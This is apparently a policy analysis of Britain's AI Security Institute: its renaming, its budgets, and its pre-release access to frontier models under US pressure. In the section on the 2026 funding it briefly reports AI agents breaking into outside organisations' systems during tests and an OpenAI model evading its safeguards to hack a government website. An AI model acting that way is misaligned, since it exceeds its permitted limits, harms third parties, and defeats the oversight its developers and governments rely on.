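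| Text | Risks named | Ruled out for AISI | Beneficiaries | Reason for the work or the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding document, November 2023 | Misuse, societal harms, weak safeguards, loss of control | No type of harm | The British public and humanity | Britain can exploit AI only if its development is safe |
| Action Plan, January 2025 | "The most significant risks", without details | Nothing | The economy and Britain's standing abroad | Influence, and keeping top researchers |
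| DSIT press release, 14 February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Bias and freedom of speech | Citizens, allies and the economy | Public confidence, then adoption and growth |
| Kyle's letter, 24 February 2025 | The same, plus risks from the models themselves | Bias and freedom of speech, with bias sent to other DSIT programmes | Policymakers and citizens | Britain cannot seize AI's opportunities without reducing its risks |
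| Written statement, 24 February 2025 | The same as in the letter | Work that would "centre on" free speech or on judging bias | Citizens, allies and democracies | Prosperity from AI is impossible unless Britain reduces the risks |
| Challenge Fund release, 5 March 2025 | Misuse, failure of critical systems, loss of human oversight | Nothing | Critical industries, the public and the economy | Confidence, then adoption and growth |
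| HM Treasury, October 2026 | Cyber, biological and "emerging" threats | Nothing, but research on jobs goes elsewhere | Infrastructure, public services, businesses and investors | Growth depends on resilience to these threats |

Growth appears in nearly every row of the table, under both governments, while the risks and exclusions vary. Ministers used the language of security to choose the Institute's subjects and that of growth to explain why they were worth funding. The February press release would list the same subjects without its sentences about growth, but a reader would hardly know what the Institute was for without those about security.

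The two arguments depend on each other through trust, and this link is weak. Kyle told the Munich audience that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, but he offered no evidence that government testing produces such trust. He also said that he could not publicly discuss the results of testing models from around the world, though Britain would share them with its allies. Knowing that tests take place may give a hospital manager some comfort, but results she will never see offer her little more. Kyle did disclose that every model the Institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, which is hardly reassuring. Competent testing will sometimes give people good reasons to delay adopting AI, but ministers did not mention that possibility when they described testing as a route to growth.

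### Why the name changed

In the ITN interview, Kyle said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", citing what he had seen of the Institute's tests for chemical, biological and radiological dangers since he took office. In the letter to Onwurah, he wrote that the name met "public expectations" of such a body. Both reasons, like Hogarth's remark, fit the continuity reading, in which the new name described work the Institute was already doing. But Kyle and Hogarth both had to defend the decision, and neither mentioned the Institute's budget or relations with Washington as a reason.

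Geoffrey Irving, a research director and then chief scientist at AISI, published *Reflections on AISI* in 2026 when he was about to leave. He did not discuss the new name. He wrote that the Institute's freedom within government had grown as it produced results, which supports the idea that good work protected it. He also told potential recruits that they could study catastrophic risks "or large-scale societal impacts" there. He was encouraging people to apply, so his account is favourable, but he evidently did not think the change had closed off societal research.

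Commentators were much more willing to name a motive. Transformer described the change mainly as an attempt to "suck up to Trump", though it added that the trend predated his return. It approved of separating AI ethics from safety, arguing that combining them had made progress on safety harder. Meyer thought the government was aligning itself with Trump. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, written for the American advocacy group ARI, only placed the new name alongside Vance's criticism of AI safety. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) treated the renaming as a sign of changing views about AI risk and warned of a dangerous narrowing.

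Neither Transformer nor Meyer cited an inside source for the motive. Their case rests mostly on timing, which fits an attempt to shield the Institute from Washington just as well. Anyone attempting that would have kept quiet about it.

Shortly before the change, Transformer noted, Kyle had told The Times that Britain would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not oppose this. The remark complicates the simplest version of the alignment reading, because a minister who wanted above all to please Washington would have had little reason to repeat a promise to regulate American companies. But his confidence shows that he had considered how Trump would react.

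## What the budgets show

If the language of security and growth protected the Institute, its budget should show some sign of it. Since 2023 ministers have announced four main sums for AISI and its forerunner. The sums cover periods of different lengths, and the earliest also had to fund other work, so annual funding is a better guide than the announced totals.

### From £100 million to £60 million a year

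The initial £100 million that Sunak's government gave the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 can't show whether the Institute's budget was rising or falling when Kyle renamed it. Two of the Taskforce's three jobs stayed with DSIT when the research team became the Institute, so the researchers may not have received all the money. Even if they did, they could have spent £50 million a year over the two financial years to March 2025, or all £100 million in one year.

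On 4 April 2025, seven weeks after the Munich speech, DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and called it "continued investment".

In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave the Institute £240 million in the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years ahead. A plan DSIT published in October 2025 gave the Institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That is £6 million a year, or 9 per cent, less than the £66 million it had in 2025–26, before inflation. According to a footnote, the money was to "maintain current operations". The £240 million could have passed for a large increase in June. Civil Service World reported that the digital money in the same settlement covered three years, and £240 million over three years would be £80 million a year, about a fifth more than in 2025–26.

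The announcements made the funding look more generous. On the day it published the plan, the department listed the £240 million in a press release, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, although Reeves had already announced the money in June. In September 2026, an opinion piece in Mint credited AISI with both the £240 million and an annual budget of about £66 million, against $10 million for its American counterpart. By then £66 million was the previous year's figure, and the Institute's yearly allocation came out of the £240 million.

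The settlement looks tighter after inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, the Institute would need £67.3 million in 2026–27 to match the buying power of its £66 million in 2025–26. It would need £68.7 million, £70.0 million and £71.4 million in the next three years, or £277 million over all four. The settlement was £37 million less than that. By 2029–30 its £60 million would buy what £55 million bought in 2025–26, a fall of 16 per cent in buying power. With inflation at 3 per cent, the fall would be 19 per cent.

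DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between years and programmes. The plan covers only research and development budgets, so it leaves out in-kind support such as computing time. The £66 million may have included one-off costs, which would explain how DSIT expected to maintain the same operations for less. Allowing for these uncertainties, the 2025 settlement roughly preserved the Institute's spending but did not raise it.

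DSIT's research budget as a whole was due to grow faster than inflation and total £58.5 billion over the four years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, would get 13 per cent more in 2029–30 than in 2025–26, before inflation. The high-risk research agency that Clifford had chaired would go from £184 million to £400 million. In DSIT's plan, only AISI's budget and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes were due to end the period lower than they began. DSIT attributed the fall in the EU payments partly to the end of a temporary guarantee.

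AISI's budget contrasts even more sharply with that of the security services. The UK government named security, health and the economy as the priorities of the 2025 review, and promised the intelligence agencies £600 million more in real terms. Four months before the review, Kyle had presented AISI as a security body. If that had given the Institute a claim on the new money, its own budget should have grown too.

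AISI drew its money from the growth programme instead. Its £240 million was 12 per cent of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, while up to £500 million went to a new Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies. Ministers had accepted Clifford's recommendation to enlarge the Institute in January, a month before it was renamed at Munich. That order of events favours the continuity reading, in which funding follows earlier plans. The settlement fell short of the recommendation, however, because it funded the Institute's current operations rather than an expansion.

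The recasting may have protected the Institute from a deep cut, but showing this would require evidence that someone in government wanted one. The published figures contain no such evidence, and the Institute could have received the same settlement even if nobody had threatened its budget.

### An extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, announced the second settlement, an "additional" £120 million for AISI. The word seems accurate here, although governments sometimes use it for money they have already promised. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a commentary from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, the Budget brought new money for AI security and cyber defence but repackaged existing money for quantum technology. techUK had asked for the AISI funding, so it had a reason to describe it as a win, but its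 readiness to point out repackaging elsewhere makes its judgement more credible.

The increase is real only if the £60 million a year it adds to survived the abolition of DSIT, which it probably did. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the government minister Ruth Anderson had confirmed that UKRI would keep its budget of £9.22 billion, exactly the sum in DSIT's plan for 2026–27. The government is unlikely to have kept to the plan for the largest body in it and abandoned it for one of the smallest.

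HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, although it spread new money for the AI Economics Institute over three years. If AISI spends the extra sum by March 2030, it will have £360 million over four years, 50 per cent more than in the original settlement. The table shows what the budget would then be each year, in millions of pounds. The last column converts the final year's budget into 2025–26 prices, assuming 2 per cent inflation.

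| How ministers might spread the £120 million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | 2029–30 in 2025–26 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Four years from 2026–27 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 83 |
| Three years from 2027–28 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Two years from 2027–28 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 55 |
| All in 2027–28 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 | 55 |

Three years seems the most likely period, because the financial year 2026–27 was more than half over when Healey spoke and the existing plan ends in March 2030. The Institute would then have £100 million a year, and even in the last year its budget would be worth 40 per cent more than in 2025–26. However the money is spread, £360 million is a real increase, since keeping pace with inflation would take £277 million. But if the money lasts only a year or two, AISI would have to hire quickly and then shrink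 to below its 2025–26 size. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also mentions a future spending review, which could change the amounts for later years.

Healey did not have money to spare. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expected debt interest to average £14 billion a year more than it had forecast in the spring, because the conflict in the Middle East had raised borrowing costs. But £120 million is less than 1 per cent of one year's extra interest. A chancellor can find that much if he wants to, so the increase is better evidence that Healey was interested in AISI than that he gave up much to fund it.

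### The rest of the AI package

The Budget's whole AI package came to more than £700 million, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026*. AISI's share was about a sixth. Sorting the package by purpose is more informative. The security items add up to £479 million:

| Item | £ million | Share of the security money |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 34% |
| Cyber defence | 154 | 32% |
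| AISI | 120 | 25% |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | 8% |

The cyber figure combines £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to defend British networks, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £24 million for hospitals, schools and other public services. In June 2025 the Sovereign AI Unit had received up to twice as much as AISI. Healey gave it £140 million, less than a third of what he gave to security. To techUK, the package seemed designed to match "changing and more pragmatic narratives around AI". That is an outside impression, but the sums are consistent with it.

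AISI received only a quarter of the security money, although it had had "Security" in its name since 2025. Most of the other projects will use AI for defence or protect networks from attack, whereas AISI's main job is to find out what models can do. The largest of the other projects is the National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Healey assigned £100 million of its budget to a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million to disease surveillance and to medicines and other countermeasures against priority pathogens. The new National Agentic Security Unit will monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and respond when they escape their intended controls. Loss of control was one of the Institute's original subjects. Calling AI risk a security matter may have brought more money into the field, but it has also brought in competitors, which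 could weaken the Institute's reputation for doing work that nobody else in Britain does.

Two of the companies that AISI tests, OpenAI and Anthropic, will also support the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, twice the laboratory's public funding. The credits only pay for using the companies' own models, although LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* described them as backing of up to £200 million, which sounds like cash. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences, are also partners. Selznick's account of co-optation gives a reason for caution, because a government whose laboratory runs on free access to two companies' products has one more reason to avoid quarrelling with them. That would matter if AISI's testers found a serious fault shortly before one of those companies wanted to release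 a model.

### Why the money came in 2026

Reeves gave AISI a flat settlement four months after ministers began calling it a security body, and Healey raised its budget by half 20 months after they did. The security framing stayed much the same between the two decisions while several other things changed, so the framing cannot by itself explain the increase.

In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got around its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. An AFP report in The Straits Times presented the £120 million in the context of these incidents and the pressure they had put on governments.

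Two details support the connection. On 12 October, Narayan spoke of preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Then, on Budget day, Healey created the Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. The government probably would not have funded the unit without the summer's events.

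The flaws in the programming language PHP, which took 32 British government services offline, made bigger headlines that week but are a weaker explanation for the package. Websites around the world went down on 22 October, only two days before Healey's announcement, and officials could hardly have assembled a package with contributions from several companies in that time. Part of it was also older than the summer incidents. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) noted that the National Cyber Security Centre had announced the Cyber Shield in May. The PHP crisis probably made the package easier to defend.

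The incidents weaken the argument that the Institute needed its security label to get more money. The developers' own systems carried out the summer break-ins during testing, with no criminal or hostile state behind them. Under the 2023 definitions, that is a safety problem, and DSIT did not include loss of control in the risks it listed when it announced the new name. An AI Safety Institute could have made at least as good a case for extra money that autumn. Narayan said in the Treasury's announcement that Britain should lead the world in "AI safety and security", and reporters described the package as funding for AI safety. The new label may still have helped less visibly, by making AISI fit naturally in a list with cyber defence and biological threats.

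AISI's reputation had also grown. In April 2026, before the incidents, the security minister told a conference of cyber specialists that the "world leading" Institute had tested Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). The speech is more persuasive than the DSIT annual report for 2025–26, in which the department praised its own Institute as the leading government capability of its kind and counted more than 30 advanced models tested. The minister had other bodies to praise, and his audience could judge the claim. Carpenter's theory would predict a budget increase for an agency that had impressed people outside its own department. But a reputation for good work builds gradually, so it better explains why Healey might have chosen AISI than why he acted in October.

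The industry body techUK also wanted the increase. It had asked for more AISI funding before the Budget, and afterwards it called the Institute a source of "technical expertise and influence". Healey met another of its requests by putting more money into a government scheme to buy research from British companies. But he did not provide the help it wanted with small firms' costs of adopting AI, or the tax credit for investment in open-source AI. Lobbying seems to have worked where it matched what the Treasury already wanted. Still, the request for AISI funding shows that at least part of the industry saw the Institute as an asset, even though its findings can embarrass developers.

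The effect of Burnham's arrival is harder to separate from that of the incidents, because he became prime minister the same summer. His reorganisation put the Institute and the AI minister closer to the people who decide budgets, and Healey replaced Reeves at the Treasury. But Burnham's concern about the risks became prominent only in the autumn, after the incidents. His arrival probably made it easier for AISI to get its case heard, and the incidents strengthened that case.

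More than one of these explanations may be true, and two settlements are too few to calculate how much each contributed. The budgets show that the new name did not soon bring the Institute more money, but not what it would have received under the old one. DSIT's bids to the Treasury before June 2025, and the Treasury's first replies, would be better evidence on this. If the Treasury first offered well below £60 million a year, and officials raised the figure by arguing from national security, that would support the protection reading, which now lacks such evidence.

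## What the record of access to models shows

The Treasury can pay for AISI's testers, but the models belong to private companies, nearly all of them American. Each company decides whether AISI sees a new model before the public does, and in 2026 the American government began to influence those decisions. AISI lost some of its access that September and regained it in October. The record of access therefore challenges the security framing in a way that the budgets did not.

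### What a developer agrees to

The Indian Express reported that AISI receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Ministers say little about how these agreements work. In January 2026 an MP asked Narayan whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done for Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Under that policy, the public may never learn that a company has refused access.

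AISI's own publications contain more detail about what its testers receive. On 1 December 2026 it reported on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) described the exercise, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. No human team defended the network, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping attackers. The staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it unaided in just over five hours, the first time they used it.

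An ordinary customer could not have run that exercise, because developers train the versions on sale to refuse such requests. AISI therefore can't do this testing by buying a subscription after release. It needs the developer to remove the safeguards as well as provide the model early.

The British government has not published a minimum period for testing. According to Semafor, the American government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework that it has also kept private. The Zero Energy result suggests that a prepared team can learn a good deal in a few days, since the slow part is building the test. But the team needs to have seen the previous models to know which test to build next.

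Narayan told the MP that AISI aims to publish its results where commercial and security sensitivities allow. Developers are told more than the public is. In another written answer on Parallel Parliament, in March 2026, he said that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. Companies face no penalty for refusing access, but they have a practical reason to grant it, because they get skilled criticism in private and can fix faults before anyone else finds them.

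### Business agreements and testing agreements

The agreement with Anthropic that DSIT announced on the day of the name change was mainly about economic opportunity. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* quoted DSIT as saying that the agreement was the work of the Sovereign AI Unit and that both sides would work together "to realise the technology's opportunities". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he hoped government agencies would use its assistant, Claude, to improve public services. He added that Anthropic would "continue to work closely" with AISI on evaluation, which implies that their work on testing began before the agreement.

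DSIT promised further agreements with leading AI companies as part of its growth programme. In July 2025 Kyle signed a memorandum with OpenAI, mostly about using AI in public services and investing in infrastructure, with a smaller part on sharing technical information with AISI. On its website, AISI describes its memorandum with Google DeepMind as an expansion of their joint research. This is closer to AISI's own work than the OpenAI memorandum, but it is not a promise to hand over each new model before release.

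The business agreements might have helped testing indirectly, since a company hoping to sell to the British government has a reason not to offend it. If they did, the effect was weak. Anthropic left AISI out of testing a major model 18 months into its agreement.

### The models AISI is known to have tested

The institute's early access to models began before its name change. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Since then, the public record has depended on what ministers, companies and journalists chose to disclose.

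In April 2026 AISI found that the first version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, a related model for general use, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's copy of the proceedings. In October Narayan said in a speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

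| Model | Developer | Date of test or disclosure | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | Late 2024 | Joint report with the American institute |
| o1 | OpenAI | Late 2024 | Joint report with the American institute |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | By January 2026 | An MP's question in Parallel Parliament, which Narayan neither confirmed nor denied |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | April 2026 | AISI's published findings, in The Next Web |
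| Claude Fable | Anthropic | By June 2026 | A minister's statement to the Lords, in Westminster Brief |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By early September 2026 | The Cabinet Office and a letter from AISI's director |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026, while Google restricted access | Narayan's speech, in The Tribune |

DSIT counts more than 30 models, far more than the table lists, so a gap in the table doesn't mean that AISI had nothing to test. Based on this incomplete list, access seems to have widened after February 2025. The number of named companies rose from two to three, and AISI had access to Mythos, which the public could not buy. But companies also released more models in 2025 and 2026 than before, so testing more of them does not prove that AISI saw a larger share.

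Ministers tended to overstate the claim. In May 2026 one told the Commons that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief. Engaging with a company can mean much less than testing its model, and four months earlier Narayan had declined to say whether xAI or Meta had provided a model.

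### American controls on Anthropic's models

While AISI was testing Mythos and Fable, the White House was working out how to see models first. On 2 June 2026 it published an executive order that gives the American government a voluntary preview of the most capable models before any other partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), explains that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

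Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amodei argued in three phone calls with officials that the flaw did not amount to a jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. The officials were reportedly unconvinced. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended the models for all its customers. The US government did not lift the controls on Fable 5 until July.

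The order's wording covered everyone, including AISI's British staff. Early access had let those staff study the models before release, but it did not entitle Britain to keep using them.

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The next month, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that companies' lists of trusted partners would need explicit government approval, although a White House official said that the government did not approve releases and that companies took part voluntarily.

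People in Britain noticed the danger before it affected AISI. In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* (in Russian). The same month, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) observed that the American government had shown it could withdraw models from service by decree. Its main point was that British organisations might need these models to defend their networks. An order like June's would stop that use as well as testing.

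### The missing model and the director's letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only. It presented the model as its most advanced for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields AISI cares about most. The Financial Times reported the following week that AISI had not received the model before launch, which the paper called a first for a major model. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

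British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with a protectionist White House. Some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but could not confirm it. The government criticised no one publicly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

Henry de Zoete gave the fullest official account in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had written to him on 7 September about the delayed meeting, and the committee wanted an answer by the 15th. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and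 talked to its industry partners, including Anthropic, every day.

De Zoete also wrote in the letter that the Institute's trusted relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account, reports that he claimed early access to some of the world's most capable models. His point seems to be that testers who have seen one leading model have a fair idea of what its rivals can do. That is reasonable for capabilities, because the leading developers are usually not far apart, but it works badly for safeguards. Each company builds its own, so a test of OpenAI's safeguards reveals nothing about holes in Anthropic's.

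### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

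The official's account is hard to reconcile with the record. Anthropic had given AISI the first Mythos in April, and OpenAI had given it GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. Business Standard, carrying Bloomberg's report, called the request a change of policy. One possible explanation is that the policy only set the order of testing, and AISI could still test a model before release if the Americans finished early. That would explain AISI's access to Astra. But American companies already had Mythos 5.1 while British testers were still without it, so the order of testing can't fully explain that case.

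If AISI has to wait for the American review, and that review takes up the whole period between a model's completion and its release, AISI has no time for a test that could change the product. ITPro took the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. If ITPro was right, AISI had already missed its chance to test them before release.

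It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that the company appeared to have complied so far, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the request led Anthropic to stop the British review. Anthropic's announcement somewhat supports LBC's version. In it, the company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access, which suggests that it did not consider the decision entirely its own.

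### How access came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. He confirmed this the next day at Imperial College London, crediting talks at the UN General Assembly and a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. He said Britain had worked with the American government and the companies to "retain" access. That wording was consistent with earlier statements by ministers, who had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

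The announcement came 17 days after the British official confirmed the White House request. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 41 days from its release. Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon and did not say whether AISI had now received Mythos 5.1. Google had said it would restrict Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts, so AISI's access was worth announcing, but Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that access to OpenAI's newest models had resumed. AISI said then that it would try the same test on other companies' models.

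Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last. He first gave the warning about relying on "someone else's technology", then said he was confident "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", according to NDTV Profit. Conversations are a weak basis for a research programme, because an American official could change his mind without breaking any published commitment.

### Did the security framing give AISI standing?

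People who credit the security framing for AISI's access to models can point to April 2026, when it was the only foreign government body with access to Mythos. A body known for studying bias might have seemed a less suitable recipient of a model with strong hacking abilities. The UK government soon used AISI's results in an open letter to business leaders, warning that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber-attacks than any model AISI had previously assessed, and that such capabilities were now doubling every four months rather than every eight.

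The experience of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts against this explanation. ENISA has always been a security body and has no reputation for policing opinions, yet it began testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks, and like AISI it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. The comparison isn't exact, because ENISA has other duties and does not specialise in testing frontier models, but the difference suggests that Anthropic valued AISI's expertise more than the word "security" in its name. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. AISI's record also goes back to 2024, when it had "safety" in its name.

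Kyle's assurance that AISI would not work on free speech also had a mixed reception. When the news about Mythos 5.1 broke 19 months later, Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, wrote that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Byrne was complaining about British law in general and does not speak for the White House, but his remark shows that changing one institute's wording could not end the dispute over censorship.

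Public accounts of the October reversal mention a minister's lobbying, the United Nations and the King, but none attributes it to the Institute's name or remit. Narayan may well have used security arguments in private, and a body called the AI Safety Institute might have faced more hostility in Washington. But the known facts fit the alignment reading best, because access changed with Washington's decisions.

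### Access as a favour

RUSI's essay uses the theory of securitisation to make the contrary case. Once governments treat the most capable models as national security assets, a small group decides who may see them, on criteria that outsiders can't read. The American government's request to AISI's suppliers followed this pattern closely. One White House office made it, the public learned of it from a leak, and nobody had to justify it to Congress or to Britain. The concession in October was equally informal. Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, predicted that more refusals would follow Mythos 5.1 and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He had a good case in September, but the reversal weakens it, and his forecast can't be tested until 2028.

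RUSI counts the renaming of AISI as one sign of this shift, but the renaming did not necessarily cause it. The US government acted after a jailbreak and after AI agents had broken into outside systems, and it would presumably have done so whatever Britain called its institute. Under its old name, the institute would still have depended on the same American companies.

The framing probably weakened Britain's argument. If a model is above all a danger to national security, it is natural for the country that owns it to protect itself first and its allies later, which is all the American official claimed to be doing. Britain replied in September that "these risks do not stop at national borders". That argument appeals to a shared danger, and is closer to the founding document of 2023 than to Kyle's speech in Munich.

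Security language also changes who has power over the developers. Both governments describe companies' cooperation as voluntary, but only the American one has shown that it can follow a request with an order. RUSI adds that a company negotiating alone is badly placed to resist. Anthropic was especially weak because the Defense Department had designated it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the military use of its models. This may be why it withheld a model from AISI in the same month that OpenAI shared one. Refusing AISI brought Anthropic some bad publicity, but another dispute with Washington could have done it far more harm.

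### What a law could have changed

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, had proposed in July 2026 that a new regulator should be able to compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The 2026 dispute shows when such a power would and would not work.

Legislation would work best on models that companies want to sell in Britain. Parliament could forbid the sale of a powerful model until AISI had tested it, wherever the developer was based, just as it can set conditions for imported medicines. The European Union already claims similar powers under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, which allow its AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American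 order.

Such a law would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain and a ban on sale would have had little effect. It also could not have overridden the June directive. If American law forbids a company to share a model and British law requires it to, the company will almost certainly obey the government that can punish it more severely, and would probably withdraw from the British market if it had to choose.

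September is the more interesting case because the White House only made a request. OpenAI and Anthropic were free to refuse but had no good excuse for doing so. A legal duty in a large foreign market would have given them one, and might have made the White House weigh its request against the companies' lost sales. RUSI similarly argues that common standards would make the pressure easier to resist, though they would not remove it. Washington could still have answered with an order, but that would have been a more public act against an ally than a telephone call.

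Compulsion might also damage the access AISI has now. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A statute could require a company to deliver a model, but it would be much harder to require the everyday help that makes a test worthwhile, such as removing safeguards properly or explaining an odd result. Ministers could reduce this risk by keeping AISI as the technical adviser and giving a separate body the power to compel access, though developers would still know that the findings would go to that body.

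Parliament could require AISI to report each time a developer refuses to provide a model, and it would not need the consent of any foreign government or company to do so. Had this rule been in place, MPs would not have had to learn about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, or infer from a minister's choice of verb whether Britain had lost its access.

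## What happened to similar bodies

The effect of AISI's new name can't be measured directly, because there is no AISI that kept the word "safety" after February 2025 to compare it with. The closest substitute is the record of other public bodies that work on AI and came under political pressure at about the same time. This comparison is more useful for ruling out bold claims than for confirming modest ones. If a security label were enough to bring in funding, other bodies that adopted one would have grown, and if the word "safety" were enough to lose funding, bodies that kept it would have shrunk. But the label could have helped AISI a little whatever happened to the other bodies.

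The bodies closest to AISI's position are its American counterpart and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, because politicians threatened both in 2025.

### The American institute under Trump

Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Sunak launched his. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

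Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after he returned to office in January 2025. This did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute (Fortune, 2025), but planned job cuts at NIST, its parent agency, then posed a more serious threat. On 19 February, five days after Kyle's speech in Munich, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees all expected imminent dismissal, and called the institute "gutted". Probationary staff are mostly recent recruits, so an institute only 15 months old was bound to have many. Fortune reported plans to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Both reports appeared before the dismissals, so they are good evidence of the threat but not of how many testers left.

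In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that reflects the emphasis on economic growth. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but promised that the centre would keep AI systems secure by national security standards.

Of the foreign cases, this sequence best supports the protection reading. The institute faced the loss of much of its staff while it was named for safety, but kept its budget and its place in NIST after it was renamed for innovation. However, it had already lasted more than three months under its old name after the Axios report. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as continuing a core mission that lawmakers, industry groups and the public supported. If he was right, Lutnick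 may have renamed a body that its supporters would have saved anyway.

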